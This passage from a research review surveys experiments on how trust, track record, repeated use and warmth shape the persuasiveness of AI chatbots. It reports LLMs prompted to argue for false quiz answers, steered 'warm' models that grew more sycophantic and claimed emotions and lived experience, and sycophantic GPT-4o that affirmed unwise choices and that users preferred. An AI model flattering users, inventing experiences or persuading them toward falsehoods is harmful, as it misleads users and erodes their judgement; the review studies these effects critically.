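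This may not have been trust in AI. Students might have followed any hint that an experimenter put on the screen, and no group received the same line from a human for comparison. But if students followed the hint even partly because they trusted AI, then some of the persuasiveness measured in experiments with unfamiliar chatbots comes from people's general confidence in AI.

People seem to gain trust in an AI as well as lose it, though. In the second experiment, about 90% of students followed an AI whose record they didn't know, so a good record could hardly add anything on questions like those. The third experiment used a harder question, which left more room for a good record to help. There, an AI with a good record persuaded 67% of students who had seen that record confirmed and 38% of those who hadn't. An AI with a bad record persuaded 21% of students who had seen that record confirmed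 and 48% of those who hadn't. Compared with having no feedback, confirmed successes seem to have raised influence about as much as confirmed failures lowered it.

The feedback in that comparison also told students that they had been wrong on two questions they had felt sure of. This may have made them more willing to defer to any advisor, which would make the gain from a good record look larger, and the loss from a bad one look smaller, than they were.

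The fourth experiment points to a smaller gain. The share of people who switched to a consistently correct AI's answer rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. But true answers were easier to defend, and they were the subject of 80% of the first conversations compared and only half of the last. With a fairer starting point, the share rose from 74% to 90%, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the problem, and another version of it was not significant.

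Reports from everyday users also suggest that people don't always lose much trust in an AI when it makes mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people respond when chatbots present false information as fact, 49% of participants said such experiences hadn't changed their trust. Another 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those reporting a large loss hadn't known about the problem and probably lost their trust during the survey, when they saw an example. These figures are also self-reported and don't measure how much participants relied on chatbots.

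### A quiz in which the AI's lead shrank

A longer series of conversations produced a different result. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Americans took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won bonuses of £10, twice the basic payment.

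Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Someone who ignored the persuader would have chosen that answer about half the time, so these rates are about 18 and 10 points higher than they would be with no influence. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. People paired with Claude got 82% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55% right when it argued for a wrong one.

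On the first question, Claude's success rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the human persuaders'. It then fell by about one point per question while theirs stayed flat, so by the tenth question the lead was about 4 points. Claude's influence, measured as its success rate above the 50% expected with no influence, fell by roughly two-fifths in under half an hour. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the same human persuaders and lost 0.8 points per question.

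Claude's success rate fell mainly when it argued for a wrong answer, by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for a right one, the rate fell by 0.5 points, which could be chance. Claude's success rate also dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after quiz takers caught it making a false claim. The researchers counted a claim as caught if the quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued against it. People who catch false claims probably know more, and might have resisted later ones anyway. But those who caught a human persuader followed that person's advice almost as often as before, so knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

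This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues. The quiz takers apparently discounted the AI even though they didn't learn the correct answers until the end of the study, whereas the students in the second and third experiments didn't discount it without feedback.

### Why people learned in one study and not the other

The most convincing explanation is that quiz takers knew enough to check the AI's answers. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) proposes that people who get no feedback use their own confidence to judge an advisor. Someone who is certain of an answer will conclude that an advisor who disagrees is wrong, while someone who is guessing learns little from the disagreement.

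They tested this with 46 volunteers, who saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which held more, and then heard an advisor's opinion. Even the volunteers who never learned the right answers came to value the more accurate advisors. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that the volunteers were right about 71% of the time, close to the quiz takers' 70%.

This matters because agreement is informative only when people's own answers are better than chance. Suppose a person is right with probability *a*, an advisor is right with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated. On a question with two answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

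*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If a person is right 70% of the time, an advisor who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 66% of questions, and an advisor who is right half the time will agree with them on 50%. A quiz taker who expected the AI to be good would therefore see more disagreement than she expected, some of it on subjects she knew well, such as who painted *The Scream*. If a person is right half the time, any advisor will agree with them on 50% of questions, however accurate it is. Students in the first four conversations were in this position, because the researchers had chosen two of their correct answers and two of their wrong ones.

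Students without feedback still judged the AI to some extent by its arguments. In the third experiment's conversations, they accepted 81% of the true answers that the AI argued for against their own view in the first four rounds, but only 48% of the false ones. Yet those who had resisted false claims were no more sceptical of the AI on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. The students' caution was reasonable because the questions were counterintuitive, and 45% of the answers that students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

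Pescetelli and Yeung point out that, outside the laboratory, learning from agreement leads people to overrate advisors who share their mistakes. A user who judges an assistant this way would come to trust one that tends to agree with her, even when both are wrong.

The studies' size and design may explain some of the contrast. If the influence of false advice fell by 1.6 points per question, it would drop by only about 6 points over five conversations, too little to detect in groups of 35 to 50 students. The quiz takers could also earn a bonus for accuracy, whereas the students had nothing to gain by checking.

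Two other explanations fit the results less well. If quiz takers had tired of the AI's style, true advice should have lost influence as well as false advice, though a small decline could be harder to see for true advice because people followed Claude's 89% of the time. They might have tired of the style, since another model's ratings found more repeated phrases in both AIs' messages than in the humans'. Believing that the persuader was an AI also did not seem to matter. About half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no less compliant than the others and showed no decline.

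The two studies' results are fairly consistent once feedback is taken into account. The quiz persuaders were right about half the time, like the mixed advisors in the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues. In that experiment, using the fairer starting point, the AI began 24 points ahead of the human advisors and finished 10 points ahead after only five conversations. Feedback seems to have made people learn faster. In both studies, the AI lost influence after being wrong, while the humans lost little or none.

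It is also possible that the AI got worse. In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend. Across all the AI conversations in the four experiments, this happened in 2% of first conversations about false answers and 13% of fifth ones. The researchers suspect that models follow instructions less well as the text they have to keep track of grows. Claude and DeepSeek also carried the whole conversation from one quiz question to the next, so their case for false answers may have weakened while people's trust stayed the same. That would explain why the decline affected only the AI and mainly its false advice, but it doesn't explain as easily why the decline was linked to catching a false claim. It would help to replace the model halfway through with a copy that had no memory of the earlier questions, because the AI's influence should recover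 if the model was the problem but not if people had learned to trust it less. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations, so newer models may be less prone to this.

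## Experiments over days and weeks that measure persuasion or advice-taking

In the track-record experiments, people got all their experience of an AI in one session. Daily users build up experience slowly, and may grow fond of an assistant or bored with it. Only a few studies have followed the same people for days or weeks and also measured whether an AI changed their opinions or behaviour.

### Three weeks with a recipe assistant

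Ischen and colleagues had 242 Dutch adults ask a virtual assistant for a recipe on 15 weekdays. The assistant, which predates current chatbots, followed a script of 10 to 12 messages. It greeted the user, offered a choice of cuisine and sent a recipe from an online database. On days 5, 10 and 15 it also recommended a lemonade from Belvoir, a little-known brand, to go with the meal. On those days participants rated their trust in the assistant, their attitude to the brand and how likely they were to consider buying it, all from 1 to 7.

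Each time, people who trusted the assistant more also liked the brand more, with correlations of 0.37, 0.43 and 0.53. But some people give high ratings to everything. If Anna rates both the assistant and the lemonade 6, and Ben rates both 3, trust and liking will correlate perfectly even if neither person's ratings ever change.

A cross-lagged model deals with part of this problem by using the order of events. The version that Ischen and colleagues used compares people with their own averages. Suppose Ben's trust is usually 3 but reaches 4 on day 10. The model asks whether he then likes the lemonade more than he usually does on day 15, after allowing for how much he already liked it on day 10:

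brand attitude (day 15) = *b* × trust (day 10) + *c* × brand attitude (day 10) + *d* × recent use (day 10) + remainder

All the quantities are differences from the person's own average, and *b* is the cross-lagged effect of trust. The model also tests the reverse, whether liking the brand predicts later trust, and found no sign of it. These are the results for the researchers' four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Day 5 to day 10 | Day 10 to day 15 |
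|---|---|---|
| More use raises later trust | Not significant | Not significant |
| More trust raises later use | Not significant | Not significant |
| More trust improves later attitude to the brand | Not significant | 0.34 |
| More trust raises later intention to buy | Not significant | Not significant |

The 0.34 estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.56. It means that when someone's trust on day 10 was one unit above their own average, their attitude to the brand on day 15 was about a third of a unit above their own average. Of the 12 cross-lagged effects in that model, only this one was significant, but it is strong enough to remain significant after a correction for 12 tests. However, the model fits the data rather poorly. The RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, should be no higher than about 0.08, but it was 0.107 here and 0.157 for intention to buy.

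The study had little chance of finding support for its two hypotheses about use, because it had hardly any light users to compare with heavy ones. Participants earned a bonus for completing at least 80% of the daily chats, and they averaged 4.7 out of 5 a week.

Average trust stayed flat, at 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81, while average attitudes to Belvoir, the brand the assistant recommended, rose from 4.55 to 4.91. Growing trust therefore can't explain the rise. Repetition might, since people often come to like what they have seen several times. A steady level of trust could also have helped each recommendation to work, but the study couldn't test this because it gave no participants a reason to distrust the assistant. Participants also rated two brands that the assistant never mentioned, which could have served as a rough comparison, but the analysis used only the Belvoir ratings.

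Ischen and colleagues conclude that persuasion takes some interaction to develop. But they first asked about the brand on the day of the first recommendation, so they can't tell how much that recommendation had already persuaded people. Their cross-lagged model also can't establish what trust causes, because it removes stable differences between people but not events that affect ratings of both trust and the brand. For example, a run of good dinners in the second week could make someone trust the assistant more and also feel better about the drink that came with them.

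### Four weekly arguments with the same model

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 770 Italian adults who each had one conversation a week with a chatbot for four weeks in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) and one model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model) for all four weeks.

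Participants began each chat by setting out their position in at least 50 words. The AI had instructions to point out fallacies in their arguments and keep them on the subject, but it had no side to defend. After ten exchanges, participants used sliders running up to 100 to rate how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how much it had felt like talking to a human. On a fourth slider, they chose how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than donate to a relevant charity.

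Opinions seem to have moved little in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). The median week-to-week change in ratings was about 10 points in either direction, and people who began highly convinced mostly stayed that way. Some of this change is probably noise, because few people put a slider in exactly the same place twice.

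Many participants nevertheless said that the conversation had changed their opinion a good deal. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that people can feel influenced without giving up their position. Another explanation is possible, because the researchers asked how much participants' opinions had changed but not in which direction. Someone who already worried about climate change and came away more worried could truthfully report both a large change and full conviction. In one sample record the researchers published, a participant was 100% convinced of their initial arguments and rated their change of opinion at 50.

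Perceived humanness was also fairly stable, with people tending to stay in the same part of the scale from week to week or move to a neighbouring part. Those who trusted language models more found their AI more human and reported more opinion change. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before every session, but the analysis treats trust as a fixed trait, like age, and the published results don't show whether average trust rose or fell. The public dataset includes four rounds of trust and opinion ratings, so other researchers could now run the kind of cross-lagged test that Ischen and colleagues ran.

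### Whether only susceptible people were persuaded

The title's claim that AI persuades "only" susceptible people rests on predictions of self-reported opinion change. A model predicted about a third of the variation in these ratings from people's traits, backgrounds and features of their conversations. Trust in language models raised the predicted change most. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of thinking hard also tended to report more change.

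To show that AI persuades only people who trust it, a study would have to show that it fails to persuade everyone else. If people with high trust reported an average change of 50 points and people with low trust reported 30, trust would predict opinion change well, but both groups would still have reported a change. This study itself had no control group, so it can't measure how much the AI persuaded people at either level of trust. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, which had a control group, the AI also persuaded people with below-average trust.

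The people Carrillo and colleagues call susceptible may not have changed their minds more than others. Agreeable people may be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation affected them, and people who like AI may rate it more generously. Some people did report more change than others week after week. In a second analysis, measured traits and conversation features explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and allowing each person their own baseline raised this to 55%. These consistent differences could reflect either real susceptibility or a habit of giving high ratings.

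The sample could also underrepresent people who resisted the AI. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and those who found the AI unconvincing or annoying had less reason to return. On the other hand, an AI that looks for fallacies is presumably less persuasive than one that argues for a position. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if an assistant argued for the same law every week for a month.

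Random assignment to four models could have shown whether capability matters over several weeks. But the results for each model mostly describe how well traits predicted people's ratings, not how much each model changed them.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation in a trial at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice about their relationships with other people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the AI. The control version kept no information from one day to the next. The memory version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The survey version received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality, which everyone had completed beforehand.

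People rated both personalised versions as much more personalised than the control, but they didn't feel closer to them or think them more competent than the control. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose by similar amounts in all three groups, each by about 0.14 or 0.15 points per session. Perceived competence is one part of trust, so by this measure trust grew with use whether or not the AI remembered anything about the user.

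Willingness to take the AI's advice also rose in every group, by about 0.08 points per session. It started lower in the personalised groups than in the control group, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. Four more days of conversation with the control version therefore raised willingness by about as much as personalisation had initially lowered it. The survey group then closed about half of the gap, while the memory group showed no clear sign of catching up.

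Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI seems to know them before they have got to know it. This can't fully explain the early drop, because on the first day the memory version had no memories yet, only instructions on how to personalise its replies. The researchers acknowledge that those instructions may have caused the drop. If so, a clumsy manner could have put people off. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailored analogies similarly made an assistant less persuasive.

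The trial also included a behavioural test after the last session. Participants listed unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. On average, the memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. Accepting a good suggestion is also not clearly overreliance. Nobody did the task on the first day, so it can't show whether five days of use made people rely on the AI more.

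The rise in willingness over the week is harder to interpret than the comparison between versions, because everyone had five sessions and there was no group with fewer to compare them with. The topics also changed from day to day. The first on the researchers' list was what makes a healthy relationship, and the third was boundaries with a particular person, which gives an AI more chance to offer usable advice. If everyone took the topics in that order, part of the rise may be due to the topics rather than growing familiarity.

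The week may also have changed whom people would ask for advice. In the control and memory groups, participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts, and by the end participants were more comfortable asking an AI chatbot than any of these people. The survey group didn't show the same decline with friends and experts. Every group talked to an AI, so it's unclear how much of the decline came from using it. But if the finding holds up, repeated use could increase an assistant's influence by leading people to ask it more questions, even if its answers become no more persuasive.

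### Advice from one conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) followed up on what people did after a single conversation with an AI. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal matter involving health, work or relationships, and a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. The researchers told everyone to treat the AI's advice with caution.

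Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People followed the advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low, and 62% followed it even when they described their problem as very severe.

These figures show that an AI can influence people's everyday choices before they have spent weeks talking to it, but they probably overstate the effect. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. Someone advised to take more walks may have been about to do so anyway. The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't rule this out, because one group got advice about a personal problem and the other about a hobby. The researchers needed a comparison group with similar problems that received no advice.

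The comparison between personalised and unpersonalised advice is cleaner. Giving the AI a person's demographic details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This gain of 4.1 percentage points is about ten times the 0.4 points that personalisation added to political persuasion in the Levers study. Luettgau and colleagues think tailoring made the advice more practical. A suggestion to exercise before work may not suit someone on night shifts, but an argument about a housing law doesn't have to fit the listener's schedule.

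Personalisation increased advice-taking here but reduced it in *Tailored to you*, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Participants in the five-day trial rated their willingness to follow the advice straight after each chat, when an over-familiar reply could still irritate them. Those in the UK study reported weeks later on what they had done, when the practical value of the advice may have mattered more. The AI's instructions for using personal information also differed.

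More experienced chatbot users were slightly more likely to follow the advice, whereas frequent AI users in the conspiracy experiments were harder to persuade. Experience may make people more wary of an AI's arguments but more willing to try its practical tips, though neither study tested this.

Following the advice had no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which could be chance. People who followed advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. So people's willingness to follow an AI's advice is poor evidence that the advice helps them.

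### What each design can isolate

| Study | Contact with the AI | What the researchers varied | Measure of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischen and colleagues | 15 weekdays | Nothing | Attitude to a brand, intention to buy |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Four weekly chats | Model and topic | Self-reported opinion change |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five daily chats | Personalisation | Willingness to take advice |
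| Luettgau and colleagues | One chat, then 2 to 3 weeks' wait | Topic, personalisation and style of advice | Self-reported advice-following |

Personalisation is the only factor these four studies properly test by experiment, and only the last two do so. None isolates the effect of repetition, which would require randomly assigning some people to one conversation and others to five. None manipulated trust either, so they can show at most that trust came before a change in attitude. Luettgau and colleagues measured how much influence remained after a delay, as did Teng and colleagues in their two-week follow-up on moral judgements. A delay after one session tests how long influence lasts, but it gives the user no further experience of the AI.

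None of these studies randomised the relationship and then measured persuasion. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, comes closer. It gave 13 people three exercise coaches over six weeks. All three ran on GPT-4o and differed only in empathy. The most empathetic coach answered remarks like "I could have done better" as a sympathetic health professional might, while the least empathetic was instructed not to show empathy.

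Thirteen people each tried three coaches that differed in empathy. They could hardly tell the coaches apart, and often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and useful. Yet their step counts rose more with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster. This suggests that warmth can change behaviour without people noticing it, but with so few participants, a holiday or a spell of bad weather could easily have affected the comparison.

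Earlier research with scripted exercise coaches gives mixed evidence on whether a stronger bond with the coach changes behavior. Li and colleagues cite work in which social and empathetic conversation strengthened people's bond with a coach and increased walking among older adults. In another experiment from that period, people came to like a friendly coach more than a businesslike one but did not exercise more with it.

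Other trials have randomised something close to a relationship with an AI without measuring persuasion. One four-week trial varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship, but mainly measured attachment and wellbeing. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked with ChatGPT every day for 28 days, assigned to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics and to text or voice. More than 40% of the conversations about personal topics involved emotional support. The trial measured whether people would choose an AI or a human in various situations, but not how much their choice then influenced them.

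Cost may be one reason why nobody has combined the two. To estimate the interaction between capability and trust, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of a weak or strong model and a new or familiar one. Suppose the interaction is 4 percentage points, as in the invented example at the start of this report, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 1,225 people in each group, or 4,900 in total, and half of them would have to use an AI for weeks before the test. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce that number, but dropouts would raise it.

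## Companionship trials: what weeks of use do to attachment and reliance

One worry about companion apps is that people who grow fond of an AI will also come to believe what it tells them. Weeks of friendly conversation would have to create attachment, and that attachment would have to make people easier to persuade. Several recent trials have tested the first step, but none has reported whether attached users are easier to persuade.

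Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how relationship-seeking an AI was, meaning how much it behaved as if it wanted a bond with the user.

### One model, five degrees of warmth

Kirk and colleagues studied warmth by changing the behaviour of a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector. Comparing a companion app with an office assistant would have revealed little about warmth, because the two products also differ in how well they answer questions.

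As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

steered activations = original activations + λ × vector

The multiplier λ controls how warmly the model behaves. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is warm and sociable, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. If a user mentions a bad day at work, the warm version might say it had been hoping the day would go better and describe a bad day of its own, while the cold version might list three ways to deal with a difficult manager.

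To find the vector, the researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, claims of emotion and lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. The training method calculates how much the vector changes the chance that the model will produce each reply:

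gain = ln(probability with the vector ÷ probability without it)

It then adjusts the vector so that the warm reply gains more than the cold one. Suppose both replies start with a probability of 2%, and adding the vector raises the warm reply to 4% and lowers the cold one to 1%. The gains in natural log probability are 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of about 1.39. In other training steps, the method subtracts the vector and aims for the opposite result, so one vector works in both directions. Training doesn't change the model's own parameters.

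Steering left the model's abilities nearly unchanged. Across the trial's range of λ, scores on most of 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. Steering was harder for users to undo than a prompt. When simulated users asked the AI to change its style partway through a conversation, the steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while the warmth of models given only a prompt changed by about 4 points.

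The model's sycophancy score, however, did rise with warmth, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The warm versions therefore also agreed with users more, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement. It also can't show how warmth combines with capability, because everyone used the same model, which was much smaller than the leading models of the time.

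### Four weeks with a warm or cold AI

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people joined a separate trial with a single session and a follow-up survey about a month later.

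This table gives the average for the warm versions minus the average for the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Participants' rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
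| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

These are differences between groups, not changes over the month. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. About half of that drop came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the other half from people coming to like the cold ones. A company that tests a warm personality only in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much its regular users will enjoy it.

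People's sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and a little faster with warmer versions of the AI. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations had finished for good. In earlier weeks people knew they would be back on Monday, so the rise may not reflect growing attachment. Over the same month, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

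Kirk and colleagues also included a behavioural test. At the end, participants could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% did so in the single-session trial. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the comparison is only suggestive. Averaged across versions, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm AI than to a cold one, so the test doesn't confirm the 6-point difference in sadness.

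Reliance is the measure in the table closest to influence, and warmth barely changed it. Participants reported whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. The reliance score combines both answers, but only the second is about acting on advice.

The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of the gap probably comes from opportunity rather than attachment, since someone who talks about her workload can try a suggestion the next morning, while someone who debates rail ownership has nothing to try.

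Attachment peaked when the AI's warmth was set to λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people find it unsettling when an AI describes a life it hasn't had. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same behaviours and found that models became warmer each year. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be close to the level that creates the most attachment.

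Giving the AI memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful participants in the trial found it, and mostly no effect on attachment. This was surprising because Kirk and colleagues, in their earlier paper on socioaffective alignment, expected more personalised AI to deepen users' relationships with it. Participants did notice when the AI remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without memory. Warmth may have partly substituted for memory, since even among people whose AI remembered nothing, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

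### Beliefs about whether AI is conscious

The trial did find one difference in what people believed about the world. At the end of the month, participants rated whether AI assistants are actually conscious, have emotions, are self-aware, and feel pleasure and pain. Users of a warm version scored 4.9 points higher on average than users of a cold one, although most people still thought AI was not truly conscious. In the single-session trial, the difference was only 0.9 points and could be due to chance.

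Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two trials. The p-value for the single-session result implies a 95% interval that reaches no higher than about 3 points, well short of 4.9. But people in the four-week trial answered their surveys on the day of their last conversation, while those in the single-session trial answered after a month without the AI. One warm conversation might have changed beliefs just as much at first, and the effect might then have faded. A better test would also have surveyed the single-session group on the day of their conversation.

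The researchers also measured these beliefs only at the end of each trial, so they can't tell whether the warm versions made people more inclined to think AI is conscious or the cold ones made them less so.

It is also unclear whether this influence came from a relationship. The warm versions claimed to have emotions and experiences, so up to 20 times in a month, their users heard evidence of a sort that AI is conscious. Repetition could have changed their minds even if they felt nothing for the AI. If a bond had made people more receptive in general, a warm AI should also change more minds on subjects other than AI, such as housing or taxes.

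### Persuasion results still to come

Kirk and colleagues collected data that could test this. For participants assigned to political topics, the AI argued for a policy in each conversation, and they rated their support for it from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The main paper gives no results for these ratings. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI each week, as well as whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers plan to report the results of these persuasion tasks separately.

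Those results could provide the most direct evidence so far on relationships and persuasion. About 1,000 people discussed politics, roughly 200 at each level of warmth. If the warm versions changed opinions no more than the cold ones in the first week but clearly more in the fourth, a growing relationship would be a likely explanation. The model was the same throughout, so a difference in capability couldn't explain that change.

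Even then, sycophancy could hide any benefit from the relationship, because a warm model that backs down whenever someone objects would argue less forcefully for its side. Participants also picked their subjects from a list of 25. If they started with those they cared about most, the later conversations would have covered subjects on which they were easier to persuade.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), from AISI, lists relationship-seeking, deception and persuasion as the three capabilities that make up AI's influence. Published results support including relationship-seeking if influence includes changing what people feel and whether they want to come back. They don't yet show that relationship-seeking helps an AI persuade people of a position.

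### Daily use of ChatGPT and Replika

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day ChatGPT trial, apparently the same one that *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* draws on. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also assigned their topics. Participants chatted for at least five minutes a day.

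People who spent more time chatting each day ended the month more emotionally dependent on the AI, as did people who trusted it more. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Both findings are correlations. Participants chose how long to chat, so dependence could have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. The researchers measured trust at the end of the month, so dependence may also have led people to rate the AI as more trustworthy. Dependence was also low early on, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

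The random assignment of voice or text should give firmer evidence, but the analysis weakened it by adjusting for time spent chatting, which the type of chatbot itself affected. After this adjustment, people who used either voice were less dependent than people who used text. Chatting time averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Among people who chatted for six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares unusually keen text users with average users of the expressive voice, which could make text look more likely to cause dependence than it is.

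People assigned to personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything, and among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. If that pattern is real, people could come to depend on an assistant they use only for impersonal topics such as history.

Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it can't show what a month of chatting does compared with not chatting. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effect they said the activity had on their relationships.

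Within the Replika group, people who saw more human qualities in the chatbot, such as feelings and consciousness, also said it had affected their social lives more (r = 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people who see a chatbot as humanlike use the same mental habits with it as with other people, so it affects them more. But in the word-game group, people who attributed more traits of a mind to a crossword also said the games had affected their relationships more (r = 0.33). A general tendency to give high ratings would explain the word-game result better than a social bond would, and it could explain part of the Replika result too.

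Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Three weeks with a companion evidently doesn't make most people want to keep it. People who seek out a companion may respond differently from people paid to try one.

### Whom people would ask for advice

An AI can gain influence if people consult it instead of someone else. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each group used one of three versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives,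 or a challenging one that questioned their reasoning. A control group used none of these.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They still leaned towards people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, so it seems to come mainly from how the AI replied rather than from a bond that took weeks to form. The ratings don't show whom participants actually asked for advice. The sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

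Participants also intended more strongly to act on the sycophantic AI's advice. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because the AI mostly endorsed what they already thought. A man who wants to end a friendship and is told he is right to may intend to follow that advice without having changed his mind. The AI may still have influenced him if he would otherwise have hesitated.

Participants' intention to act on advice did not grow during the three-week trial, whereas willingness to take advice rose each day in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues. The only rating of the conversations that increased over the three weeks was feeling understood by the AI, even though it kept no memory between conversations. A similar measure fell in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. That trial and the three-week trial used different models, topics and questions, so it's unclear whether people usually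 feel more or less understood by an AI over time.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. If people choose their everyday assistant this way, the AI with the most chances to influence them may not be the one that argues or advises best.

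### Feelings that carry over to a new chatbot

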